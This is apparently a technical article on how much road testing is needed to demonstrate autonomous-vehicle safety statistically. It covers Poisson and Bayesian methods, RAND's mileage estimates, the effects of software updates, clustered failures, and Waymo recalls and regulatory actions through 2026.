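In every row, a vehicle with a true interval of exactly 100,000 hours passes 5% of the time. The extra driving raises the chance of passing only for vehicles with a longer true interval. Allowing one collision instead of none adds 174,000 hours to the test, and allowing ten instead of nine adds about 126,000. NIST recommends allowing as many collisions as possible without making the test unacceptably long.

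Military testers face the same trade-off. *Reliability Test Planning*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), calls the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Its example fixes the consumer's risk at 10%. A test of 7,780 miles that allows one failure then has a producer's risk of 58%, while a test of 18,550 miles that allows five failures lowers it to 32%. DOT&E sets no standard for either risk and leaves each programme to justify the levels it chooses.

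The tester has to choose the number of allowed collisions before the test begins. Suppose a developer plans a zero-collision test of 300,000 hours, has one collision, and then continues to 474,000 hours under the one-collision rule. A vehicle with an M of 100,000 hours now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer may also extend the test to 630,000 hours after a second collision, the probability rises to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. In their account of the ISO example, a failure ends the test, and the developer may have to modify the system and start a new test. They also review sequential tests, which let the tester check the results along the way but have stricter pass criteria to compensate.

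### Measuring M, and comparing it with a human benchmark

Passing the test shows that M is probably above the target, but not how far above. To estimate M itself, a fleet has to have enough collisions for chance to average out. Under the Poisson model, a count of x collisions typically varies by about √x from one test to another, so its relative error is about 1/√x. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a fraction δ either side of the estimated collision rate, the number of collisions and the hours of driving are

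x = (1.96 ÷ δ)²

T = x × M

The factor 1.96 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that covers the middle 95% of a normal distribution. With δ = 0.2, x is 96 collisions. If M is 100,000 hours, the fleet would need to drive about 9.6 million hours to have that many, which would take 100 cars about 11 years of nonstop driving. The interval for M would then run from roughly 83,000 to 125,000 hours. Halving the margin to 10% quadruples the requirement to 384 collisions and 38 million hours.

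A short test leaves far more uncertainty. After three collisions in 300,000 hours, the best estimate of M is 100,000 hours, but the exact 95% interval runs from 34,000 to 485,000 hours. A vehicle that collides less often takes longer to test, because collecting 96 collisions takes ten times as many hours when M is ten times as long.

Regulators and the public may care less about the exact value of M than about whether the vehicle collides less often than human drivers. Let M₀ be the human interval and A the fraction by which the vehicle's collision rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the length of a comparison, rewritten in hours, is

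T = M₀ × (1 − A) × [(z_C + z_P) ÷ A]²

Here z_C is 1.645 for 95% confidence and z_P is 0.842 for 80% power. The value for 95% is lower than 1.96 because the test is only for whether the vehicle is better than the benchmark. For a rate 20% below a benchmark of 100,000 hours, the formula gives 12.4 million hours, or 14 years for 100 cars. Over that time, a vehicle that matches the benchmark averages 124 collisions and the better one averages 99. Each count typically varies by about 10 or 11 by chance, so a much shorter test could not reliably tell the two vehicles apart.

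Kalra and Paddock's formula uses a normal approximation, which they recommend only when more than 30 failures are likely. With 95% confidence and 80% power, that limits the formula to improvements of up to about 30%. The table compares the formula with exact Poisson calculations for a benchmark of 100,000 hours.

| Vehicle's collision rate | True M, hours | Test length by the formula, hours | Exact test length, hours |
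|---|---|---|---|
| 5% below benchmark | 105,000 | 235 million | about 240 million |
| 20% below | 125,000 | 12.4 million | 14.1 million |
| 50% below | 200,000 | 1.2 million | 1.9 million |
| 67% below | 300,000 | 464,000 | 915,000 |
| 90% below | 1,000,000 | 76,000 | 474,000 |

The formula is close enough for small improvements, but for a vehicle that collides 90% less often, it gives 76,000 hours, which is too low by a factor of six. Even a test without any collisions takes 300,000 hours.

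The safer a vehicle is, the less driving it takes to show that it beats the benchmark. A fleet of a hundred cars would need 16 years if its collision rate is 20% lower than the benchmark, but about six months if the rate is 90% lower. Those six months would show only that the vehicle is better than the benchmark. To show that it is at least ten times better, the fleet would have to drive 3 million hours without a collision.

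Relaxing the requirement also shortens the test. Kalra and Paddock mention that a vehicle expected to be better than human drivers could be approved if it is shown to be at most slightly worse. Their formula would give 5.5 million hours instead of 12.4 million if regulators tolerated a rate up to 10% above the benchmark and the true rate was 20% below it.

### RAND's answers in miles

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report made the three calculations (for passing a zero-collision test, measuring a rate and beating a benchmark) a standard part of the debate about autonomous vehicles. The statistics were already common in reliability engineering, and the report added US data on deaths, injuries and crashes. The table gives the report's results, with the time that 100 cars would take at 25 mph in brackets.

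| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles without an event to show that the rate is no higher, at 95% confidence | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Miles to measure the rate within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
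| Miles to show a rate 20% lower, at 95% confidence and 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A fleet of 100 cars was larger than any at the time. Google, the leading developer, had 55 cars, which drove themselves 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without a death. At 95% confidence, that record shows only that they caused fewer than one death per 434,000 miles. Human drivers average one per 92 million miles, and demonstrating that rate would have taken about 200 times as many miles without a death.

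Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", at least for deaths and injuries before release. For a vehicle only 5% better than human drivers, the comparison of death rates would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years. They also considered every improvement from 5% to 90% impractical to demonstrate for deaths with 100 cars. This holds up even though their formula fails at the upper end. For a 90% improvement it gives 70 million miles, less than the 275 million for a test without any deaths, while the exact answer is 435 million miles, or 20 years. (Kalra disclosed that her spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. Anyone can check the calculations from the published rates.)

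Some press accounts give 225 years instead of 500 for the comparison with human drivers. Both figures appear in the report and in the version that Kalra and Paddock published in a journal in September 2016. The 225 years, or about 5 billion miles, are an intermediate step that leaves out power. With z_P at zero, a vehicle that really is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing. Raising the power to 80% increases the distance to 11.3 billion miles and the time to 518 years, which the report's summary rounds to 500. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on Engineering.com, reports both times but misprints the 5 billion miles as 500 billion.

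A test on this scale would itself involve many deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates that vehicles 20% safer than human drivers would be expected to cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles. Over 11.3 billion miles, the number rises to 99. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over the same distance, so the test would save 25 lives if it replaced human driving, but would add 99 deaths if the cars drove extra miles just to collect data.

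Even RAND's distances may be too short, because the calculation treats the human rate as a known constant. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that a full comparison would have to allow for error in both the human and the autonomous vehicle rates. Koopman (2025) calls the RAND paper dated in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He writes that the human rate varies widely with circumstances and that companies have an incentive to pick a favourable one.

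The size of the human sample can matter as much as the size of the test fleet. Cruise's benchmark for San Francisco ride-hailing drivers rests on about 66 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, so its margin of error is about 24% either way. An autonomous vehicle with a crash rate 20% below that benchmark would have only about an even chance of demonstrating its advantage at 95% confidence, however many hours it drove. Recording more human driving would improve those odds. National crash counts are so large that this sampling error hardly matters, though underreporting still does.

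### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, soon replied to the RAND report on the same mailing list. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he suggested that crashes might be the important measure. Seat belts and airbags prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Bishop estimated from RAND's graph that it would take about a million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human-driven one. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

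RAND's own figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million miles, but Bishop's may suit an autonomous vehicle better. A developer that counts every crash its cars are in should use the human rate per vehicle involved, which was one reported crash every 301,000 miles in 2024. Multiplying that distance by 3.0 gives about 900,000 miles.

Bishop's estimate of a year of driving, however, assumes no crashes during the test, and a car that crashes half as often as human drivers would pass such a test only 22% of the time. A test that allows for some crashes must be longer, but it is still far shorter than any test based on deaths. By the exact calculation, showing that such a car beats the benchmark takes 19.4 times the human interval, at 95% confidence and 80% power. For Bishop's kind of benchmark, that is about 5.9 million miles if the human interval is 301,000 miles. His 100 cars would take almost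 six years at 10,000 miles a year each, or about three months if they drove nonstop at 25 mph.

Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability". That is true of deaths, which human drivers average about one of per 90 million miles, but too strong for crashes. At RAND's benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 19 crashes in 10 million miles. A vehicle with half that rate would average 9.5, and the test would have about a 75% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than human drivers.

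Whether crashes can stand in for deaths depends on how severe the crashes are. If autonomous vehicles had the same ratio of crashes to deaths as human drivers, halving their crashes would also halve the deaths. But a car might avoid most low-speed bumps and still fail to detect the occasional pedestrian on a dark road, so its crashes would fall much more than the deaths it causes. If it had half as many crashes but each was twice as likely to kill, deaths would not change. Bishop's point about seat belts and airbags supports a similar ratio for people inside the car, but neither protects a pedestrian. Measuring the ratio directly would mean waiting for deaths, which would take the billions of miles of driving that he hoped to avoid.

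## Where the constant-rate assumption fails

The test lengths calculated so far use the Poisson model with a single collision rate. That rate describes a fleet in service only if the test driving resembles the later driving, the vehicle stays the same, one collision doesn't make another more likely, and the rate stays constant over time. None of these conditions holds exactly. Some violations make the estimate of M too high or too low by a factor of two or more, and others make its margin of error too narrow.

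### Test driving that differs from later use

A collision rate that varies from road to road does no harm in itself. Suppose a vehicle spends a share w of its hours on roads where its mean time between collisions is M₁, and the rest on roads where it is M₂. Its overall interval follows from

1/M = w/M₁ + (1 − w)/M₂

and the Poisson model still works with this average. The trouble starts when w changes between the test and the service. The table shows M for a vehicle that averages 1,000,000 hours between collisions on quiet suburban roads and 100,000 hours on busy city streets.

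| Share of hours on city streets | M, hours |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 |
| 20% | 357,000 |
| 50% | 182,000 |
| 80% | 122,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 |

A developer who does 20% of its test hours on city streets, then runs a taxi service with 80% of its hours there, overstates M by a factor of 2.9. Reversing the two shares understates M by the same factor. With these two road types, the error can't exceed a factor of ten. If the test leaves out a road type, the error has no such limit, because nobody has measured the collision rate there.

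The wrong mix of roads also weakens the zero-collision test. To demonstrate an M of 300,000 hours at 95% confidence, the vehicle must drive 900,000 hours without a collision. It would do this about once in 1,600 attempts on the taxi service's roads, but once in 12 on the test roads.

Developers can correct for the mix afterwards if they log hours and collisions separately for each road type and weight each rate by that road type's expected share of driving in service. But in the example, the weighted test needs 3.9 times as many hours as a test on the right mix to be equally precise, because most of the risk in service comes from roads that make up only a fifth of the test. It is better to drive more on the dangerous roads from the start. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, leave such weighted testing to later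 work and assume that the test matches expected use.

A real fleet's mix of driving conditions keeps changing. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Waymo suspended them in May 2026, brought them back in stages, starting with Phoenix according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and suspended them again in November. A change in its overall collision rate during that year could come from the change in roads alone. Weather matters too. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Testing only in dry weather would not have exposed that fault.

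### Software updates and old mileage

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles, because those miles were driven with the old program and even a small edit can have large effects.

If hours driven on one software version don't count as evidence for the next, a fleet can never demonstrate an M longer than about a third of the hours it drives between releases. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week at 25 mph and gets new software every eight weeks drives 1.28 million hours on each version. With no collisions at all, that demonstrates an M of only 427,000 hours at 95% confidence. To demonstrate a rate of one death per 10 million hours, the developer would have to freeze the software for 3.6 years and leave known faults unrepaired in the meantime.

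The usual reply is that most updates leave most behaviour intact. If engineers improve how a car recognises traffic cones, it probably still stops at red lights as it did before, so its old miles remain good evidence about red lights. Zhao and colleagues make a related argument about cars with a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine-learning software, that brings the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. If that subsystem prevents most collisions and stays the same, the overall collision rate may stay roughly constant as the rest of the software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because new software makes different mistakes, which the subsystem may be worse at catching.

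How much the miles driven before an update still count depends on how high the collision rate could be in the situations the update changed. Suppose a vehicle has a mean time between collisions of 1,000,000 hours, and an update alters its behaviour in 1% of its driving. If the collision rate in that 1% rises a hundredfold, the mean time between collisions falls to about 503,000 hours. To show that the altered 1% contributes no more than a tenth of the old overall collision rate, the developer needs 300,000 hours without a collision in those situations, which would take 30 million hours of ordinary driving to accumulate. The old miles therefore save much driving only if the developer can identify the affected situations and stage them on a track or in simulation.

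Waymo's experience with school buses shows how hard it can be to identify the situations a software change affects. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do. Combined with existing features that keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, the change led some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing to conclude that they were in its way and drive on. An engineer with a list of the modified features would have had little reason to retest school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault was present in all 3,067 driverless vehicles and led to 12 citations but no collisions before Waymo finished replacing the software in November.

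Several kinds of evidence could justify carrying miles over:

- An impact analysis traces which functions depend on the modified code. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) makes this a step in every field update. Its case study is AV2.0, an end-to-end system from the British developer Wayve. The analysis is harder there than in software with separate modules, since retraining one large network can alter any of its responses.
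- Regression tests check that old abilities survive. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) deals with how to select and rank test cases after an update, using a driver-assistance system with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control as its example.
- Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded drives and count how often their decisions differ. This gives a direct estimate of the 1% in the calculation above, although the recorded traffic cannot react to what the new version does.

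These checks make it more likely that an update did no harm, but they don't settle how much the old miles should count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and the calculation makes the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with them. The paper combines experience from before the change with weighted evidence from after it, which reduces the new driving required. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a line of work from 2020 that starts from evidence that a system is "no worse" in its new situation than in the old one.

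A much simpler calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the target is 100,000 hours, and the old miles and the checks make an engineer sure with probability q that the new version has an M of 1,000,000 hours. If the engineer is wrong, the new version only just misses the target. After T hours without a collision, the odds in favour of the good version are

q/(1 − q) × exp(0.9 × T/100,000)

The engineer is 95% sure once the odds reach 19 to 1. Getting there takes 83,000 hours from a starting probability of 90%, 233,000 hours from 70%, and 327,000 hours from 50%. The last figure is slightly more than the 300,000 hours a fresh zero-collision test requires, though the comparison is loose because 95% confidence is not a 95% probability. The hours needed therefore depend heavily on the starting probability, which a developer can check against its own release history. If one release in five has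 introduced a serious fault, 90% is too high a starting probability for the next one.

### Collisions that come in clusters

Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a single fault can cause collisions in many of them before the operator reacts. The rule that many cars can share the test driving then no longer holds. A thousand cars encounter more situations than one car does, but they all test the same program.

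Suppose each fault causes a cluster of c collisions. A count of x collisions then contains only x/c independent events, so its relative error grows from 1/√x to √(c/x). The table shows the effect for a vehicle with an M of 100,000 hours.

| Collisions per cluster | Margin of error after 96 collisions | Hours to measure M within 20% | Chance of passing a 300,000-hour zero-collision test |
|---|---|---|---|
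| 1 | 20% | 9.6 million | 5% |
| 2 | 28% | 19 million | 22% |
| 4 | 40% | 38 million | 47% |
| 10 | 63% | 96 million | 74% |

With clusters of four, the 95% interval for M after 96 collisions runs from about 71,000 to 167,000 hours, instead of 83,000 to 125,000. The effect in the last column is more worrying. A vehicle that has its collisions four at a time averages 400,000 hours between clusters, so there is a good chance that the whole test will fall between two of them. The tester believes that a vehicle this bad has a 5% chance of passing, but it passes almost half the time. Reducing that to 5% would take a test of 1.2 million hours.

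Even rare clusters of collisions can widen the margin of error. If 99 faults in 100 cause one collision each and the hundredth causes 20, the variance of the count is 4.2 times its mean, whereas in the Poisson model the two are equal. The margin of error doubles, even though five collisions in six still occur singly. Statisticians call this overdispersion and usually correct for it by estimating the ratio of variance to mean from the data, then multiplying the margin by the square root of that ratio. This works for common events, but a fleet's three or four collisions are too few to estimate the ratio.

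Incursions into freeway construction zones are a real example, although they are not collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one Waymo incursion in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Over those 38 days, the variance of the daily counts is 5.6 times the mean. If collisions clustered to the same degree, the margin of error would be 2.4 times as wide as under the Poisson model. The estimate is rough, since Waymo restricted its freeway driving for part of the period. Part of the clustering must also come from the roadworks, because many cars encounter the same closure on a busy route in one night.

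Two 2022 papers on software in general, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for correlation between tests instead of assuming independence, and again calculate the most pessimistic conclusion that the assessor's beliefs permit. Operators can also keep clusters of collisions small by taking the whole fleet off the road after the first unexplained collision, before other cars repeat it.

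### Rates that change over time

If a vehicle improves over years of driving, as developers expect, a single rate fitted to all those years describes neither the early vehicle nor the current one. Suppose M doubles every year, from 100,000 to 800,000 hours over three years, while the fleet drives the same number of hours each month. Dividing total hours by total collisions gives about 238,000 hours. If M instead fell from 800,000 to 100,000 hours along the same curve in reverse, the result would be the same. The pooled figure understates the improving vehicle's current M by a factor of 3.4 and overstates the deteriorating vehicle's by a factor of 2.4.

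A nonhomogeneous Poisson process drops the constant rate and keeps the independence. The rate becomes a function of time, λ(t), and the chance of no event up to time t is exp(−Λ(t)), where Λ(t) is the total of the rate up to then. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fits this model to the reports that companies testing in California must file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The events are disengagements, in which the human driver takes over, so the results concern collisions only indirectly. For car i, the event rate on day t is

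λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day and λ₀(t) is a rate per mile common to the company's fleet. Including the distance prevents a month with little driving from looking like an improvement. The data cover Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019, as *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) explains. For λ₀(t) the researchers compared three standard curves from software engineering with a flexible one, a spline, that follows the data more freely. In one of the standard curves, the Musa-Okumoto model, the rate falls as engineers remove faults, but ever more slowly. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the same kind of data to plan tests.

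Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. These models assume that each failure reveals a fault, which engineers then try to fix, and they extrapolate the trend to predict the distance to the next failure. The Goel-Okumoto model's predictions were too optimistic, two other models' were too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto's came closest to the right spread. After the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, most gave a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the rate is constant over that distance, the mean is about 11,000 miles.

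However, a good forecasting record gives little assurance about the latest update. Zhao and colleagues warn that a change can break the trend and even raise the failure rate sharply, and the model has no data about this until the next failure. If an update cut M from 1,000,000 to 100,000 hours, a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop would take six weeks on average to have its first collision on the new version, and the fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would take four or five days. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth models for planning tests but reject them for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

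### California's freeway order of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways over incidents that involved no reported collisions. A spokesperson attributed the order to "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, on 5 November according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A day later another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101, and called the episodes "largely isolated". It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After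 Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. After the incursions of 18 May it restricted freeway driving and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel to install new software. The update was intended to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the software by 29 June. The November incursions show that the repair was incomplete or did not cover the closures the cars met.

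None of the three cars on Route 101 had a collision, so the incident did not change M. But three incursions are too few to show much about the danger. At 95% confidence, three without a collision are compatible with a collision in up to 63% of incursions. Even a far smaller risk would matter. Suppose a fleet has one incursion per 100,000 hours, and one in 50 of them kills a road worker (both figures are illustrative). For a vehicle with an M of 100,000 hours, these collisions would shorten M by only 2%, but they would cause one death every 5 million hours, which by itself is two-thirds of the death rate of US human drivers at 25 mph.

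The DMV had good reason to act before a collision. Since every car had the same software, the closure on Route 101 was evidence about the whole freeway fleet. It is less clear whether the order reduces total harm. People still make the trips, either on surface streets or with human drivers on the same freeways, and we can't tell from the incursions alone which option is more dangerous.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Closures are a better unit for this than hours of driving, because most hours contain no closure. If the cars handled about 3,000 varied closures, on the road or staged, without entering any, the same arithmetic as in the zero-collision test would give 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

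## Combining road tests with earlier evidence and staged release

Developers cannot show that a vehicle meets the strictest targets through road tests alone before release. They can combine the tests with other evidence, or release the vehicle in stages and learn from each stage. Engineers studied both options long before robotaxis existed, because software in aircraft and nuclear plants posed the same problem.

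### The limits set out in 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates for software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time between failures must be about 10 billion hours. Ten copies running side by side would take 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

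Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10^-7 per hour "ultrareliability" and rates from 10^-7 to 10^-3 moderate. An M of 100,000 hours corresponds to a rate of 10^-5, well inside the moderate range, so their argument does not rule out demonstrating it. One death in a billion hours counts as ultrareliability, and the EU's indicative criterion is on the boundary between the two. Car developers can also test far more copies of a system. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten, whereas Waymo has thousands of cars.

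Repairing each fault as it appears does not shorten the process enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from each of six programs and extended it to the 10^-9 requirement. For one program, the trend implied that 23 faults would have to be removed and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years on average. Across the six programs, the shortest average time to find the last fault was 45,000 years.

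Faults that often cause failures show up early in testing, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one improves reliability only slightly. In the paper's example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

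A good development process is also weak evidence that a product will meet its target. Suppose a company has used the same method for n products and all of them met their targets. For an assessor who knows nothing else about the method, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that probability is 90%.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but still far short of 10^-9. Later writers often said they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5. They rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because what a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence about it.

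### Why T hours give an even chance of another T

If engineers knew the mean time between collisions, M, the chance of driving another T hours without a collision would be exp(−T/M), whatever had happened before. In practice they have to infer M from the record. In a Bayesian analysis, they start with a prior distribution, which describes what they believe about the collision rate λ = 1/M before the test. They then apply Bayes' theorem. They multiply the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the test result at that rate, and rescale to get the posterior distribution.

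Littlewood and Strigini represent ignorance by a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. After T hours without a collision, the posterior density is then T exp(−λT), and averaging over it gives

P(no collision in a further t hours) = ∫ exp(−λt) × T exp(−λT) dλ = T ÷ (T + t)

A car that has driven for some time without a collision has a 50% chance of driving that long again without one. After 100,000 hours without a collision, it has a 9% chance of driving another million. The chance is 95% for only about the next 5,300 hours, a nineteenth of the time already driven.

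The forecast is so cautious because cars with very different values of M can produce the same clean record. A car with an M of 1,000,000 hours has a 90% chance of driving 100,000 hours without a collision, but a car with an M of 50,000 hours still has a 14% chance. A clean record therefore makes the first car more likely but doesn't rule out the second, which would probably collide soon.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. It treats one collision per hour as no less plausible than one per million hours, and nobody who believed that would put a car on the road.

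### Updating a more informed belief

Engineers who know something about the vehicle usually describe their belief with a gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. The probability of k collisions in T hours is proportional to λ^k × exp(−λT). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, so the update is simple addition:

prior (a, b) → posterior (a + k, b + T)

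The prior therefore works roughly like a record of a collisions in b hours, which the assessor adds to the real one. The chance of a further t hours without a collision is

[(b + T) ÷ (b + T + t)]^(a + k)

The even chance above comes from setting a = 1 and b = 0. Another standard choice for an assessor with little knowledge, a = ½ and b = 0, gives 71%, so the forecast depends on which values the assessor chooses even when they know little.

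*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows how to choose a and b from earlier experience, such as simulation or a similar vehicle. The engineer states an expected rate μ and a variance σ², which is small if the experience is a good guide to the new vehicle. Then b = μ/σ² and a = μb.

The table shows the probability that M is at least the target of 100,000 hours, starting from each of two priors. The weak prior (1, 10,000) has an expected rate of one collision per 10,000 hours but is very uncertain. The strong prior (2, 400,000) has an expected rate of one per 200,000 hours.

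| Evidence | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before any driving | 10% | 91% |
| 100,000 hours, no collision | 67% | 96% |
| 300,000 hours, no collision | 95% | 99% |
| 300,000 hours, 3 collisions | 38% | 83% |
| 300,000 hours, 6 collisions | 4% | 40% |

To be 95% sure that the vehicle meets the target, an engineer with the weak prior needs 290,000 hours without a collision, almost as many as the classical test requires. An engineer with the strong prior needs only 74,000. The difference comes entirely from what the two engineers believed beforehand.

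If that belief is wrong, the test corrects it slowly. Six collisions in 300,000 hours suggest an M of 50,000 hours, yet the engineer with the strong prior still gives the vehicle a 40% chance of meeting the target. After 30 collisions in 3 million hours, the choice of prior has little effect, and the two engineers' expected collision rates correspond to M values of 97,000 and 106,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme case, in which an assessor wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already put that chance at 46% before the test, which then raises it by four percentage points.

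An encouraging prior can even lengthen the test. Morton and colleagues found that earlier experience always increases the testing required if it points to a rate exactly at the limit. For example, the prior (10, 1,000,000) puts M at around 100,000 hours with fair certainty. To become 95% sure that M is at least 100,000 hours, the engineer needs 570,000 hours without a collision, nearly twice the classical figure. This is because much of the prior probability lies just below the target, and it takes a lot of driving to distinguish an M of 95,000 hours from one of 105,000.

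### Conservative Bayesian inference

The values of a and b are hard to justify. An engineer might have good reasons to be 90% sure that a vehicle meets its design goal, but little reason to prefer one complete probability curve over another. Conservative Bayesian inference, mentioned earlier for software updates, doesn't require choosing a complete curve.

In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states two partial beliefs. One is the probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The other is a lower limit on the rate, since a tyre can burst even on a perfectly programmed car. Many priors fit both beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the rate is below a required bound p.

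Suppose the goal is stricter than the bound and the test has no failures. The worst prior then follows in three steps:

- The probability θ must lie somewhere between the floor and ε. The worst place is ε itself, because a clean record is least likely there and so does the least to confirm the belief.
- None of the remaining probability lies between ε and p, because a vehicle there would satisfy the claim.
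- All of it lies just above p instead. A vehicle there breaks the claim, but has the best chance of any such vehicle of producing a clean record.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior compatible with the beliefs gives a lower result. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is below p is at least

θ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × exp(−(p − ε)n)]

Setting this equal to the desired confidence c and solving for n gives

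n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

The main example uses RAND's benchmark for the human death rate and sets the vehicle's goal a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the vehicle meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it matches human drivers, compared with 275 million miles in RAND's classical test. An assessor who is only 10% sure beforehand needs 476 million miles, and one who is 50% sure needs about the same distance as RAND's test.

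The earlier calculation for software updates expresses this worst case in hours, with a goal of 1,000,000 hours and a requirement of 100,000. At a prior confidence of 90%, it gave 83,000 hours.

A single collision during the test greatly increases the driving required. The worst prior then moves θ from the goal down to the floor, because a collision is strong evidence that the vehicle is not nearly perfect. If the floor is one collision in 100 million hours, the requirement rises from 83,000 hours to 766,000. If it is one in a billion hours, the requirement rises to 996,000. The classical requirement rises only from 300,000 hours to 474,000. Because the result after a collision depends on a floor that nobody can measure, the method works best for events that a good vehicle is unlikely to have during the test, such as deaths.

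The saving also depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing it from the separate safety subsystem described earlier, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They concede that nobody has solved how to justify sufficiently strong beliefs. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer relying only on its past products would need eight in a row that met the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. Driving RAND's 275 million miles requires no such belief, and a company whose fleet drives 4 million miles a week would finish in 16 months.

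### Staged release

An operator can ask whether a vehicle is safe enough for the next few months rather than for its whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a rule for expanding a fleet. Each period of operation without a mishap justifies a limited further period, which they call the confidence horizon.

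The simplest version starts from the probability P that the driving system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. With probability 1 − P it has one, and the method again assumes the worst about how often it strikes. Let x be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have survived the driving so far. The chance that the fleet also survives a next period k times as long is at least the smallest value, over all x, of

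[P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × x]

The worst case is a moderately safe vehicle, because a very unsafe one would already have had a mishap and a very safe one is unlikely to have one soon. For P = 92% and k = 5, the worst-case vehicle has an M of about 2.7 times the hours already driven.

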